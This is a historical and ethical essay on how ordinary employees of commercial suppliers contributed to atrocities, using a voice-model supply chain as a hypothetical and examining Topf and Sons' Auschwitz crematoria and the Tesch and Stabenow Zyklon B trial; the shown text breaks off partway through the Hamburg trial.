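# How ordinary engineers come to build harmful systems inside commercial supply chains

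## The question and the terms

Atrocity infrastructure is the equipment, materials or information systems that people use to carry out mass killing, persecution or comparable crimes. Commercial firms have supplied much of it, and most of the people who did this work had ordinary jobs. They drew plans, fitted pipes, priced bids, wrote code and sent invoices. They did not plan the crimes, and few of them seem to have enjoyed cruelty, but many knew enough to object and kept working.

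Topf and Sons, the German engineering firm that built the crematorium ovens at Auschwitz, is the standard example. According to the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, in *Touring exhibition "Industry and Holocaust"*, the usual explanations do not fit the firm's owners and staff: they were not fanatical Nazis, nobody forced them, they knew precisely what their technology was for, and they could have reduced or ended their dealings with the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, "without serious consequences". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes in *Topf and Sons* that business people like these rarely if ever harmed anyone directly, but that the killing often could not have gone ahead without them.

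*Doing Business in Zones of Legal Risk* (2026) covers 205 cases of corporate involvement in atrocity crimes across 36 countries and concludes that such involvement is neither isolated nor uncommon. It is harder to say how far the case of the German furnace maker Topf applies to the others. In *The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust*, the criminologists van Baar and Huisman (2012) found that ordinary explanations of corporate crime do fit Topf: the urge to survive, competition between departments, company culture, and the habits and excuses that make wrongdoing feel normal. They also judged that the extraordinary circumstances of the Nazi regime crucially influenced the firm's motives and opportunities, and the lack of any control over it. A comparison between Topf and a present-day software company can therefore show that two engineers occupy similar positions, but not that they are equally guilty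 or that the software company is heading toward what Topf did.

### A chain and its parts

A supply chain is the sequence of firms and teams whose contributions combine into a finished system. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives a simple, benign example. A company develops a voice-recognition model. A second company buys the model for a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer, so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. A hospital then uses the tool on its patients.

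The voice company is a component supplier, a firm that provides a part, material or service that others build into the finished system. The diagnostics company is the integrator, which assembles components into a working system for a particular customer. Upstream means further from the point where someone uses the system on people, and downstream means nearer to it. The voice company is upstream of the hospital, and its own suppliers of chips and computing time are further upstream.

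Now suppose that another integrator buys the same voice model and builds it into a system for picking out dissidents on tapped telephone calls. The model is dual use, meaning that it has both a legitimate and a harmful use. An engineer who spends the week making it more accurate does the same work for both customers and could honestly describe that work in the same words. (Export-control rules use "dual use" for goods with civilian and military applications. That draws a different line, because a military use can be legitimate and a civilian one can be monstrous.)

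Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) think the AI supply chain looks more like a network than a line. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, they collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted from them the relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They count one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, a definition broad enough to include both the people who label training data and ordinary users. A cloud provider may also train models and sell applications, and data from users flows back to improve the models upstream. "Component supplier" and "integrator" are therefore roles in a particular deal, and a firm can be a supplier in one deal and an integrator in another.

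Firms can build a chain like this without a sinister motive because, as Cen and colleagues explain, they work more efficiently when they specialise. But specialisation also makes it hard to tell who did what. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, adds that the people in these networks often document or disclose little about what they depend on, or who depends on them.

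### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017) writes in *Designing Responsibility* that so many people in large organisations contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Blaming individuals risks punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

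The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, sets out the four levels at which she saw the problem operating. First, no single person in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Second, separate groups write separate modules, often on top of outside code. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, it runs on hardware, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine or the interface between them. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers now build on pre-trained models that are already the work of many hands.

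None of this makes responsibility impossible to trace. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through pre-trained components an addressable technical challenge, and they attribute the barriers to how people produce and sell software rather than to anything inherent in it. Thompson is also more optimistic than most about individual responsibility, if one describes the outcome narrowly enough. Perhaps nobody at an oil company is responsible for "the environmental harm" of a spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no one at the imaginary voice company is responsible for the persecution of dissidents as a whole, but somebody approved the sale, and somebody may have tuned the model for noisy telephone lines.

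Thompson concedes that the total of every individual's share of blame can still fall well short of the harm. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about particular acts before asking who is responsible for the whole crime.

Atrocity does not fit this literature very well in one respect. Thompson and Nissenbaum had mostly failures in mind, such as oil spills, bank collapses and faulty software, where nobody wanted the harm. A mass crime has people who planned and ordered it, and their guilt is not in question. The responsibility of everyone upstream of them is still puzzling. The presence of an obvious culprit may even make it easier for a supplier to feel that the matter of blame is settled, a process the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement. But an engineer who knowingly helps is still responsible for helping, however much worse the person giving the orders may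 be.

### Three questions about each person

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). There must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, with some control over it. The person must be able to know and consider the possible consequences. And the person must be free to choose. For someone at work in a supply chain, these turn into three practical questions:

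1. What did this person know?
2. What could this person have changed?
3. What would refusal have cost?

Knowledge is the one people most often deny, sometimes truthfully. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several parts interact, and appear only when the system is in use. Suppliers can also be unaware of risks when a customer tells them little about what the part is for.

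Still, ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. Thompson accepts it when it was neither deliberate nor negligent. In Thompson's view, an executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's specific act to be responsible. It is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The International Commission of Jurists (2008), a human-rights body of judges and lawyers, asked eight jurists when companies and their officials could bear legal responsibility for international crimes. Its approach similarly covers companies that intended the abuse, should have known it would happen, or were wilfully blind to it. On this view, an engineer whose customer lied about being a hospital has an excuse, but one who deliberately avoided asking does not. Working far from the scene does not prove innocence either. The Place of Remembrance's *Accessories and Accomplices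 within the Company* documents that office staff at Topf who never visited Auschwitz knew of the planned gassings.

The second question is about power, which is easy to confuse with knowledge. A person might have been able to stop or slow a delivery, alter the design, attach a condition to the sale, or only warn someone senior. Their position in the supply chain can give them knowledge without power, or power without knowledge. Cen and colleagues describe resources and control concentrating at the top of the AI supply chain while use and risk expand at the bottom. Brown points out that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A person who sees the harm may therefore have to rely on someone who never sees it to change the component.

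The replaceability argument is that one's contribution makes no difference because someone else would supply it. Thompson replies, convincingly as far as blame goes, that if this excuse works for the first person, it works equally well for every replacement, and nobody is responsible for something that several people were ready to do. Thompson therefore adopts a modified test of causation, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, two firms that are each ready to supply the voice model cannot excuse themselves by pointing at each other.

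This does not settle whether a refusal would have helped anybody, which depends on how many firms could make the part, how quickly, and how well. Someone who is wrong to use replaceability as an excuse may still be right that the customer would have found another supplier by the end of the month.

As for cost, Thompson observes that officials who plead that they "had no choice" seldom mean it literally. They usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. Aristotle's example was a ship's captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and a fair judgement has to specify which alternatives were realistically available. For an employee, refusing might lead to an awkward meeting, a lost bonus, dismissal, prison or death, and it would be absurd to treat all of these as compulsion. It also matters who bears the consequences.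 A refusal might lose the firm a minor contract but end the engineer's career, or it might hurt the firm far more than the engineer. What people feared may also differ from what would have happened. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that refusal meant death has a much better excuse than someone who expected a smaller pay rise.

### How to tell whether a safeguard worked

A safeguard here means anything intended to keep a supplier's work from being used to cause harm, such as an export licence, a contract clause, an ethics code, an audit, a staff protest or a resignation. Three questions test whether it made any difference to the people exposed to that harm: did supply stop or change, did the change last, and did another supplier fill the gap?

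If the voice company cancels its contract with the surveillance integrator, the safeguard passes the first test. It fails the second if the company signs a similar contract two years later. It fails the third if a rival delivers an equally good model a week after the cancellation, which would leave the people whose calls the police are tapping no better off.

By these tests, the existence of a policy is very weak evidence. Brown gives an example from hardware. A Brazilian federal police investigation in 2021 found that companies had been illegally extracting gold from the Kayapó indigenous land since 2015, and the metal may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles. Codes of conduct and audit processes for suppliers already existed. When reporters asked, Google pointed to the rigour of its code, while Apple said that since 2009 it had directed the removal of more than 150 smelters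 and refineries from its supply chain. Apple gave the better answer because it cited actual removals, but we still can't tell from it whether those refiners simply sold to somebody else. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that professional standards of care give people a baseline for judging conduct but do not guarantee accountability on their own.

The size of a protest has the same weakness. Ten thousand signatures on a petition are good evidence that ten thousand people object, but managers can still ship the product. A few specialists whom the firm cannot easily replace might have more effect by declining the work. To find out, one would look at deliveries rather than the number of signatures.

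These tests can count delay and degradation as effects, because both are changes in supply. Ignoring them would make the tests too harsh, since a rival's substitute may arrive late, cost more or work worse, and during a mass killing a delay of weeks can save many lives. Deterrence is harder to detect, because a protest might lead a firm never to bid for some future contract, and a bid that nobody made leaves few traces. Private deals are also hard to trace, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the public documents behind their map omit them. Where the records do not settle whether supply continued, the effect counts as unknown rather than as a success.

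The tests also measure only effects. Someone who refuses to help with a crime has still not taken part in it, even if a colleague takes over the job. There can be good reasons to refuse even when it changes nothing else.

### Where people disagree about the harm

No reasonable person disputes that an extermination camp is harmful, but other cases are less clear, chiefly military work. Its defenders argue that states may lawfully defend themselves, that their armed forces need suppliers, and that better information can make force more discriminating. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry partly supports the last claim, because remote-controlled robots can give operators information they would otherwise lack and so help them think through a tactical decision. Critics reply that a supplier loses control over whom the customer targets after delivering a system. They can cite the same entry's warning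 that acting from thousands of miles away may weaken a person's sense of responsibility and grasp of what the action means.

Both arguments deserve consideration where the dispute is real, and calling the product "harmful" at the outset would assume the answer. The three questions are useful even while the dispute is unresolved, because two engineers who disagree about whether an army should have a targeting system can still agree on what its builders knew about the intended targets, whether they could have changed the design, and what happened to those who declined to work on it.

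## How Topf and Sons came to build the Auschwitz ovens, 1939–1945

The master brewer Johann Andreas Topf founded the firm in 1878 in Erfurt, in central Germany, to build furnaces. By the First World War it was one of the world's leading makers of malting equipment for breweries, and it also sold boilers, chimneys, grain stores and ventilation systems. It added cremation ovens in 1914. The ovens brought in only a small share of total sales, according to *A Perfectly Normal Company*, a history by the Erfurt memorial Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne.

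The Depression nearly bankrupted the firm. Annegret Schüle's *Industrie und Holocaust* (2018) recounts how a director told a staff meeting in 1933 that the founder's grandsons, Ludwig and Ernst Wolfgang Topf, had forfeited the right to run the firm because they were "comrades to Jews". The brothers joined the Nazi Party that April and kept their inheritance. They also continued to employ communists and people whom the regime persecuted as "half-Jews". State orders for granaries then raised turnover from one million Reichsmarks in 1933 to five million in 1938, so the firm was no longer in danger by the time the SS became a customer.

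Kurt Prüfer, the engineer in charge of the cremation ovens, had built his career on making cremation dignified. His ovens gave off no smoke or smell and kept the flames away from the body. He chaired the local branch of a cremation society, lectured to the public, and insisted that cremation must not "sink to the same level as carcass incineration". The Cremation Act of 1934 and later regulations set similar standards. A public health officer had to rule out an unnatural death, each chamber could hold only one body at a time, the operator had to keep each person's ashes separate, and nobody was allowed to speed up the burning.

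### The first camp ovens

On 17 May 1939 Prüfer drew a transportable oven that was more like a refuse incinerator than a crematorium oven. In *Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne*, a later account based on new research, Schüle treats this drawing as the point where the firm broke with its own principles. That October a front organisation ordered one for "Aktion T4", in which Nazi officials murdered about 70,000 people from psychiatric and care institutions in 1940 and 1941. The SS, the T4 officials and Topf tested the oven in November or December 1939 at Buchenwald, a concentration camp near Erfurt. Dysentery was then killing prisoners in a compound there where the SS had crammed more than 3,000 Jews and Poles.

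Topf probably hoped for more T4 business than it got. One or two of its ovens went to the killing centre at Brandenburg, and a Berlin competitor, H. Kori, equipped the other five centres. Schüle argues that nobody could have designed and improved such ovens without knowing their purpose. This is convincing evidence that the designers knew the ovens were for disposing of bodies outside the law, but it is less conclusive about how early Prüfer knew of the T4 murders in particular, since the officials kept them strictly secret and placed the order under a false name.

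Topf soon built fixed ovens for Buchenwald and Dachau. Some new designs replaced the usual square, coffin-sized opening with a rounded one, which let the SS burn several bodies at once, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Topf also sold the camps ash containers and fireclay plaques, which in a lawful crematorium identify one person's remains. Until about 1942, families of some German prisoners who died at Buchenwald could pay to receive the ashes. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance reports that the camp filled a container with random ashes, added a plaque and engraved the lid. Topf's engineers knew that their ovens mixed the ashes, so they had good reason to suspect that the plaques falsely identified the remains.

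Prüfer and his superior, Fritz Sander, mostly borrowed methods from refuse burning and the disposal of dead animals, and later from brickmaking. In Schüle's view, the real novelty was that they had lost all inhibition about using those methods on people.

### Ovens and ventilation for Birkenau

In the autumn of 1941 the SS was planning a huge camp for Soviet prisoners of war at Birkenau, three kilometres from the main Auschwitz camp, and wanted a large crematorium there. Prüfer designed an oven with three muffles, the chambers that hold the bodies, and on 4 November the firm confirmed an order for five of these ovens. By early December he had also designed an eight-muffle oven. The SS then turned Birkenau into an extermination camp while still building it, and Prüfer planned four large crematoria with the SS building office. Schüle puts their combined capacity at up to 8,000 bodies a day.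 Schüle counts 70 muffles in Topf's camp ovens, 46 of them at Birkenau; an older count by the memorial gives a total of 77.

When Topf supplied ventilation for the gas chambers, it began helping the SS kill people as well as burn their bodies. Two of the crematoria had gas chambers in the cellar, where poisoned air would not clear by itself. Karl Schultze, head of Topf's ventilation department, designed a system that replaced the air quickly, so the SS could use the cellars for one mass killing after another.

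Prüfer also worked on the gas chamber. He suggested heating it with waste heat from the ovens. This suited the SS because Zyklon B, the pesticide it used for the killing, needs a temperature of about 26 °C to evaporate well. The SS accepted on 6 March 1943, in reply to a Topf letter of 22 February. But the fans that drew air through the ovens overheated, and within weeks the SS summoned Prüfer and Schultze to Auschwitz. The firm had to take the fans back at its own expense, according to an SS record of the meeting reproduced in translation by PHDN, a website that rebuts Holocaust denial.

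Accounts differ on where Topf's complicity begins. Jean-Claude Pressac, a French pharmacist who started out as a Holocaust denier and changed his mind after studying the building records, dated the firm's part in the crimes only from its work on the gas chamber equipment. At a public discussion in 2005, some long-serving employees of the successor company excused the firm altogether. One said that Topf had merely "disposed of" corpses, and another that the Jews would have died even without the ovens. The first claim is wrong because Topf also supplied ventilation for the gas chambers. As for the second, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum identifies the speed of corpse disposal as the main limit on the pace of killing at Auschwitz, so the engineers who sped it up contributed to the killing even if they never handled the gas.

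### One order, many desks

The firm handled an order from Auschwitz much as it handled an order for a brewery. Office staff priced the bid, and several workshops made the parts. The shipping department packed the parts and sent them by rail, and the accounts department wrote the invoice. A few dozen people did this work, in a firm that had employed 1,150 at its peak in 1939. Management did not try to hide it from the other employees.

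A telephone memo of 17 February 1943 about a missing fan shows some of what the office staff understood. Its writer described the fan's destination as the "gas cellar" in Crematorium II. Ludwig Topf, the works director Gustav Braun, the commercial manager Max Machemehl and the head of purchasing Florentin Mock all handled the memo. Mock could read this in plain German nearly a month before the ventilation began running, though a purchasing manager might not normally learn what a fan is for. Any of the four could have asked a question or held up the fan, and Ludwig Topf could have stopped the delivery altogether.

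Heinrich Messing, the fitter who installed the system, also knew what it was for. He worked at Birkenau from January to June 1943, including 35 hours of overtime in one week that March. In his service report for that week, he wrote that he had fitted a duct for the "undressing cellar" and, on 13 March, put the ventilation of "cellar 1" into operation. The SS called the undressing cellar a morgue, and "cellar 1" was the SS's cover name for the gas chamber. A morgue does not need an undressing room, so the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance reasonably concludes that Messing knew the plan before the killing there started.

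Messing was a communist whom the Gestapo had imprisoned for several weeks in 1933, and Topf was the first firm to employ him afterwards. At work he belonged to a circle of communists who ran a resistance group and distributed illegal leaflets. In DW's *The German company that enabled the Holocaust* (2020), Rüdiger Bender, who chairs the memorial's support association, says that Messing could in theory have sabotaged or at least delayed the job, and did neither. That is true, though a former political prisoner working inside Auschwitz had far more to fear from a suspicious fault than his employers in Erfurt had from declining an order.

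The bookkeeper Willy Wiemokli was even more vulnerable. The regime classed him as a "half-Jew" and had imprisoned him in Buchenwald in 1938. Topf hired him after his release. His work included checking Prüfer's sales. *Kurt Prüfer*, a set of teaching materials from Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne based on the firm's papers, includes the sales list for January to March 1941. Nine of its 24 entries are orders from the SS or its camps. The others come from customers such as town councils, a hospital, a veterinary office and a railway-carriage works. The Nazis murdered Wiemokli's father at Birkenau in July 1943. TIME reports that after the war Wiemokli still gave a statement defending Ernst Wolfgang Topf. He could have changed almost nothing about the deliveries, and it would be perverse to judge him as we judge the owners.

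### What they got out of it

SS orders averaged 1 to 2 per cent of Topf's turnover, and the SS paid so late that the firm had to send reminders. Bender, whom Pierre Hazan interviewed for *When business helped a genocide*, rules out both money and ideology as the firm's motive.

Orders that make up very little of a company's business can matter much more to one employee, as the SS orders did to Prüfer. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum calculates that about 40 per cent of Topf's oven sales went to the SS, and Prüfer earned a commission on each oven. On 6 December 1941 he asked the brothers for a bonus for designing the three-muffle and eight-muffle ovens, mostly at home in his spare time. He called the designs groundbreaking "for later times too". Machemehl noted on the letter that the firm had paid Prüfer 150 Reichsmarks on Christmas Eve.

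Ludwig Topf got an exemption from military service with the help of the SS. The army had drafted him in late 1941, and two applications to release him had failed. On 21 November Prüfer wrote to Karl Bischoff, the head of the SS building office at Auschwitz, and asked for a telegram urgently requesting Topf's presence to discuss the new oven. Prüfer supplied the wording and falsely told Bischoff that Topf had worked on the design himself. Topf never went to Auschwitz. Eight of the eleven communist workers whom Schüle can name also had exemptions, so staying out of the army may have mattered to the firm's workers as well.

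Bender thinks the best clue is the rivalry between Prüfer and Sander, two engineers who disliked each other and each wanted to prove himself the better. Prüfer had the contacts with the SS but needed Sander to sign his business letters. An earlier Dutch article, *De ovenbouwers van de Holocaust* (Huisman and van Baar, 2010), emphasises the wish to limit losses and a "culture of perfection". These explanations fit together well enough, and none of them requires anybody to have hated the victims.

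One employee, the Social Democrat and pacifist Georg Reinl, refused to make aircraft parts for the air force, and the management accepted this without fuss. Schüle knows of no similar refusal by anyone who worked on the SS orders.

### The resignation of February 1941

The brothers had an easy chance to leave the oven business in February 1941, before any of the Birkenau orders arrived, when Prüfer resigned after 21 years at the firm. In his letter, which Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS* prints in translation, he complained that his salary had fallen from 630 Reichsmarks a month to 360 (426 with commission). He raised no objection to the work, but mentioned his sick wife and the brothers' broken promises of a raise, and wrote that "I, too, have my pride".

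German employers could veto a resignation during the war, and the Topfs vetoed Prüfer's the day after he resigned. They told him they didn't need to list their reasons, since he knew best what urgent tasks he was working on, and offered to discuss his pay. According to Hazan, Prüfer's raise was 24 Reichsmarks, or 5.6 per cent.

Accepting Prüfer's resignation letter would have given the brothers a way out, because he designed every oven that Topf supplied to the camps. They could have truthfully told the SS that their specialist had left, without criticising the SS or refusing an order, and they would have lost perhaps 2% of their turnover. They already knew that the ovens they had delivered to Dachau, Buchenwald, Gusen and Auschwitz broke the cremation law. But the gassings at Auschwitz had not begun, so they could still have withdrawn before the worst of the killing there.

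If Topf and Sons had refused the work, a delay to the Birkenau crematoria in 1943 seems the most one could have hoped for, and even that is unproven. Kori, a competitor, was ready to step in, and it eventually supplied 19 concentration camps and the extermination camp at Majdanek. Its ovens were cheaper and had a single muffle, and it isn't clear how quickly it could have matched what Prüfer built at Birkenau, though Prüfer might also have taken his designs to a competitor. A shortage of ovens would not have ended the killing. In the summer of 1944, when the SS was murdering more people than even Topf's ovens could handle, it burned bodies in open ditches. The brothers show no sign of having considered refusing. In February 1945, after Soviet troops had liberated Auschwitz, their firm was still helping the SS plan a replacement for Birkenau in Austria.

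### Sander's patent letter

Fritz Sander was 66 in 1942 and the senior man in furnace construction. On 14 September he sent the brothers a five-page report arguing that Prüfer's ovens were wrong for Auschwitz because they burned large numbers of corpses too slowly. He had designed an alternative on his own initiative, a four-storey oven modelled on a refuse incinerator. Bodies would slide down sloping grates and catch fire from the bodies burning below. After two days of preheating, the oven would need no other fuel.

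Sander acknowledged the moral objection in writing. He told the brothers he was "quite aware" that people must regard such an oven "purely as a facility for extermination", and that reverence, separate ashes and "emotions of any kind" would have to be abandoned. He justified going ahead on the grounds that the existing ovens probably worked that way already and that special wartime conditions in the camps made such methods indispensable.

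Finally, Sander argued that the authorities were presumably asking other firms for fast ovens too, and that those firms would be looking for the cheapest design. He therefore wanted Topf to apply for a patent "so that we can secure priority". He used the premise of the replaceability argument, that someone else would supply the ovens, as a reason for Topf to hurry. He also cannot have thought his own contribution made no difference, because the point of a patent is to stop others from copying an idea worth having.

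The German word translated as "extermination" is *Vernichtung*, which Topf's trade also used for destroying refuse, so in this sentence Sander may have meant the destruction of corpses. But other evidence makes it hard to believe that he knew no more than that. Every order Prüfer handled crossed Sander's desk, and when a Soviet interrogator later accused him of having known about the mass killing, Sander defended his work without disputing the accusation.

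The letter shows that Sander was already writing about wartime necessity in September 1942. This counts against Huisman and van Baar's conclusion that the excuses seem to have formed only after the Holocaust, though their conclusion may hold for most of the staff.

The firm applied for the patent on 26 October, but it never received one and never built the oven. (The US Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes the application to Prüfer, but the report and the drawing are Sander's.) Prüfer objected to the design because he had observed that charred body parts tended to stick even to steep surfaces, and he expected them to block the grates. He wanted a ring-shaped oven based on a brick kiln instead. The SS began preparing for it in 1943, but Topf didn't build it because the firm had no spare capacity.

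### What the engineers told their interrogators

Soviet officers arrested Prüfer, Sander, Schultze and Braun in March 1946. Western scholars could not see the file of their interrogations until the Soviet Union collapsed. The historian Gerald Fleming learned of it in May 1993, according to The Holocaust Chronicle's *The Technology of Death*, and published extracts in the *New York Times* that July. Prisoners in Soviet custody had strong reasons to minimise their guilt and to say what their captors wanted, so their answers are most useful where the firm's papers can confirm or contradict them.

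Prüfer admitted to five visits to Auschwitz, the first at the beginning of 1943, but the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance has established that he went to Birkenau at least a dozen times. He also said that he had known since the spring of 1943 that the SS was gassing innocent people. Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Preservation of Evidence* corrects this to the spring of 1942. Prüfer planned the four crematoria between those dates, so with the later date he could claim to have designed them without knowing about the gassings. But in February 1943 his firm had written to the SS about heating the gas chamber, which is very hard to reconcile with his having learned of the gassings that spring.

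He was franker about what he saw. In the extract reproduced by The Holocaust History Project, he described about 60 corpses, women and men of different ages, waiting for cremation one morning in the spring of 1943. He watched six of them burn and concluded "that the furnaces were working well".

When asked why he had carried on, Prüfer said that he had a contract, that his work was important to the Nazi state, and that the Gestapo would certainly have killed him for refusing. Facing History's *The Technology of Mass Murder*, which reprints the exchange, notes that scholars have found no German whom the regime executed for refusing to take part in the murder of Jews. Prüfer might still have believed he would be killed. Yet he had tried to leave the firm over his salary in 1941, and nobody had threatened him. He also spent his evenings improving the ovens and then asked for a bonus, so it seems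 unlikely that he was working out of terror.

Sander answered that it was his duty as a German engineer to use his specialist knowledge to help win the war. He compared himself to an aircraft engineer, whose machines also kill people. But an oven for burning murdered prisoners did nothing to win the war, and duty is an odd explanation because, by his own account, nobody had asked him for the design.

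Schultze gave the most legalistic defence. In the extracts in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials* (despite the title, he was never a defendant at Nuremberg), he said he had thought the victims were criminals, some of them sentenced to death for offences against the German army. He also said he had followed Ludwig Topf's directions, respected his country's laws, and feared losing his job and possibly being arrested. Prüfer, however, had said that Schultze was at Auschwitz with him in the spring of 1943, when the women's bodies were lying there. Schultze's appeal to the law is also weak, because the use of the ovens his fans served violated Germany's cremation law every day.

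### What happened to them

Topf's fitters had screwed the company nameplate onto the ovens at Buchenwald, as they did on every job. After the camp was liberated on 11 April 1945, American investigators used the nameplates to trace the ovens to Erfurt. On 27 April Ludwig Topf met the works council to agree on a story. He proposed saying that the firm had supplied standard ovens in the normal way of business and had prevented epidemics by doing so. The council saw no cause for concern. An epidemic did break out at Buchenwald in October 1939, but Prüfer had drawn the first mobile oven five months earlier.

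The Americans arrested Prüfer on 30 May and released him two weeks later. Ludwig Topf, expecting to be arrested next, poisoned himself on the morning of 31 May. In his farewell letter he wrote that he and his brother were innocent and that he had always been decent, "the opposite of a Nazi".

Sander died of heart failure a few weeks after the Soviets arrested him in 1946. Prüfer, Braun and Schultze each received 25 years in a penal colony. Prüfer died there of a stroke in 1952, and the Soviets released the other two in 1955. Hazan reports that Messing later received a decoration for his anti-fascism, although Hazan's dates for Messing's imprisonment and time at Auschwitz do not match the memorial's.

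Ernst Wolfgang Topf went west in June 1945 and never stood trial for his part in the murders. Prosecutors in Wiesbaden investigated him as an accessory to murder but dropped the case. He founded a new company there, which was to concentrate on ovens for crematoria and refuse. In 1957 the journalist Reimund Schnabel published two of the old firm's documents about its dealings with the SS, and Topf disputed their authenticity. His new company went bankrupt in 1963. Until his death in 1979 he maintained that the ovens were innocent and that the SS had misused his products in a way nobody could have foreseen.

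## Zyklon B, the freedom to refuse and the courts, 1941–1948

Ernst Wolfgang Topf's excuse, that the SS had misused an innocent product, is far more plausible for the gas than for the ovens. Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide), and fumigators used it to rid ships, barracks and clothing of vermin. During the war its main purpose was killing lice, which spread typhus. A camp could order it to delouse blankets or to murder people, and a clerk who saw only the order might be unable to tell which.

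Bruno Tesch's Hamburg firm, Tesch and Stabenow, had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe, according to *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, which combines his sworn statement with sales figures from his bookkeeper. Tesch owned 45 per cent of the shares until 1942, when he bought the rest. The firm took the orders, but another company manufactured the gas and shipped it directly to the customer. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the account of Tesch's trial in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1947), the firm also sent technicians to carry out fumigations and taught soldiers and SS men how to use the gas.

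The bookkeeper, Alfred Zaun, extracted these sales to concentration camps from the firm's accounts:

| Camp | 1942 (kg) | 1943 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Auschwitz | 7,479 | 12,175 |
| Sachsenhausen | 1,438 | 2,914 |
| Majdanek (Lublin) | 0 | 1,628 |
| Neuengamme | 180 | 427 |
| Gross-Rosen | 0 | 430 |
| Ravensbrück | 0 | 352 |

Auschwitz took about four-fifths of the total in 1942 and two-thirds in 1943, and paid roughly 116,000 Reichsmarks over the two years. Degesch, the pest-control company behind Zyklon B, was a subsidiary of the metals firm Degussa and the chemicals group IG Farben. In *Profits and Persecution*, a lecture on German big business, the historian Peter Hayes (1998) puts Degesch's profit on sales to Auschwitz and Majdanek at only about 40,000 Reichsmarks between 1941 and 1944.

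### The travel report

Tesch was away on business about 200 days a year. He dictated a detailed report on each journey and divided the typing evenly among his secretaries. The reports went into the office files, where other employees could read them.

The stenographer Anna Uenzelmann testified that Tesch came back from Berlin in about June 1942, dictated a report and told her that Zyklon B was being used to gas human beings. She said he seemed as shocked as she was. Erna Biagini, who ran the registry, remembered reading in a report from around that year that the gas could kill people as well as vermin.

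The bookkeeper Emil Sehm gave the most damaging account. He said that in the autumn of 1942 he found a report in the files on a meeting between Tesch and senior officers of the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces. According to the report, the officers told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed to kill them with prussic acid instead. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in an enclosed space, as one does with vermin, and agreed to train the SS. Sehm took away a note of what he had read and told an old friend, Wilhelm Pook, who advised him to get rid of it. He burned it the next day.

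In Uenzelmann's account Tesch is horrified by something he has learned, while in Sehm's he is a consultant who helps to plan it. Biagini's evidence is weaker than either, since anyone in the trade knew that prussic acid could kill a person, and Tesch suggested that she had seen his answer to a student's question. She also denied having seen anything about a meeting with the High Command. Nobody produced the report at the trial. Pook and his wife partly confirmed Sehm's story, but they had discussed it with him before testifying, which the court's legal adviser called "undoubtedly unfortunate".

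Tesch's lawyer argued that such a careful man would never have left a state secret in an open file. But the Topf papers show that people do put surprising things in office files. Tesch had also sworn that Sehm "had no reason to wish me ill" and owed him gratitude for past help, which makes it harder to explain why Sehm would have invented the story. Tesch probably knew by mid-1942, though the evidence that he proposed the method depends on one man's memory of a document.

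Sehm knew about the killing but had no authority over the sales. Burning the note destroyed what might have been the only copy outside the firm. Sales to Auschwitz rose by more than 60 per cent the following year.

### The Hamburg trial

A British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn in Hamburg from 1 to 8 March 1946. The charge was that they had supplied poison gas used to exterminate Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". All three pleaded not guilty.

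The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the officers on the court and summed up the evidence, told them that they must be sure of three facts:

1. The SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B.
2. Tesch and Stabenow had supplied the gas.
3. The accused knew that the SS would use it to kill human beings.

The gassings were easy to prove. Perry Broad, who had served in the camp administration at Auschwitz, described how they worked and named the countries the victims came from. Wilhelm Bahr, a former medical orderly, said that he had himself gassed 200 Russian prisoners of war at Neuengamme in 1942. (The prosecutor's figure of four and a half million people gassed at Auschwitz was far too high. Historians now put all deaths there at about 1.1 million.)

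The defence suggested that the SS must have had other sources of gas, since it had killed so many people and operated all over occupied Europe. The prosecutor replied that Tesch and Stabenow had a monopoly in the area. Zaun's figures made it very difficult to deny that at least a large part of the gas had come through the firm.

The remaining question was whether Tesch knew what the gas was being used for. The prosecutor conceded that the direct information available to Tesch had been "of the scantiest", because the SS worked in secrecy. He relied on the testimony of Sehm, Biagini and Uenzelmann. The judge advocate thought that the real strength of the case lay in the kind of man Tesch was, and reasoned that someone so thorough must have known every little thing about his business, including how much gas was being bought by Auschwitz, his second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943.

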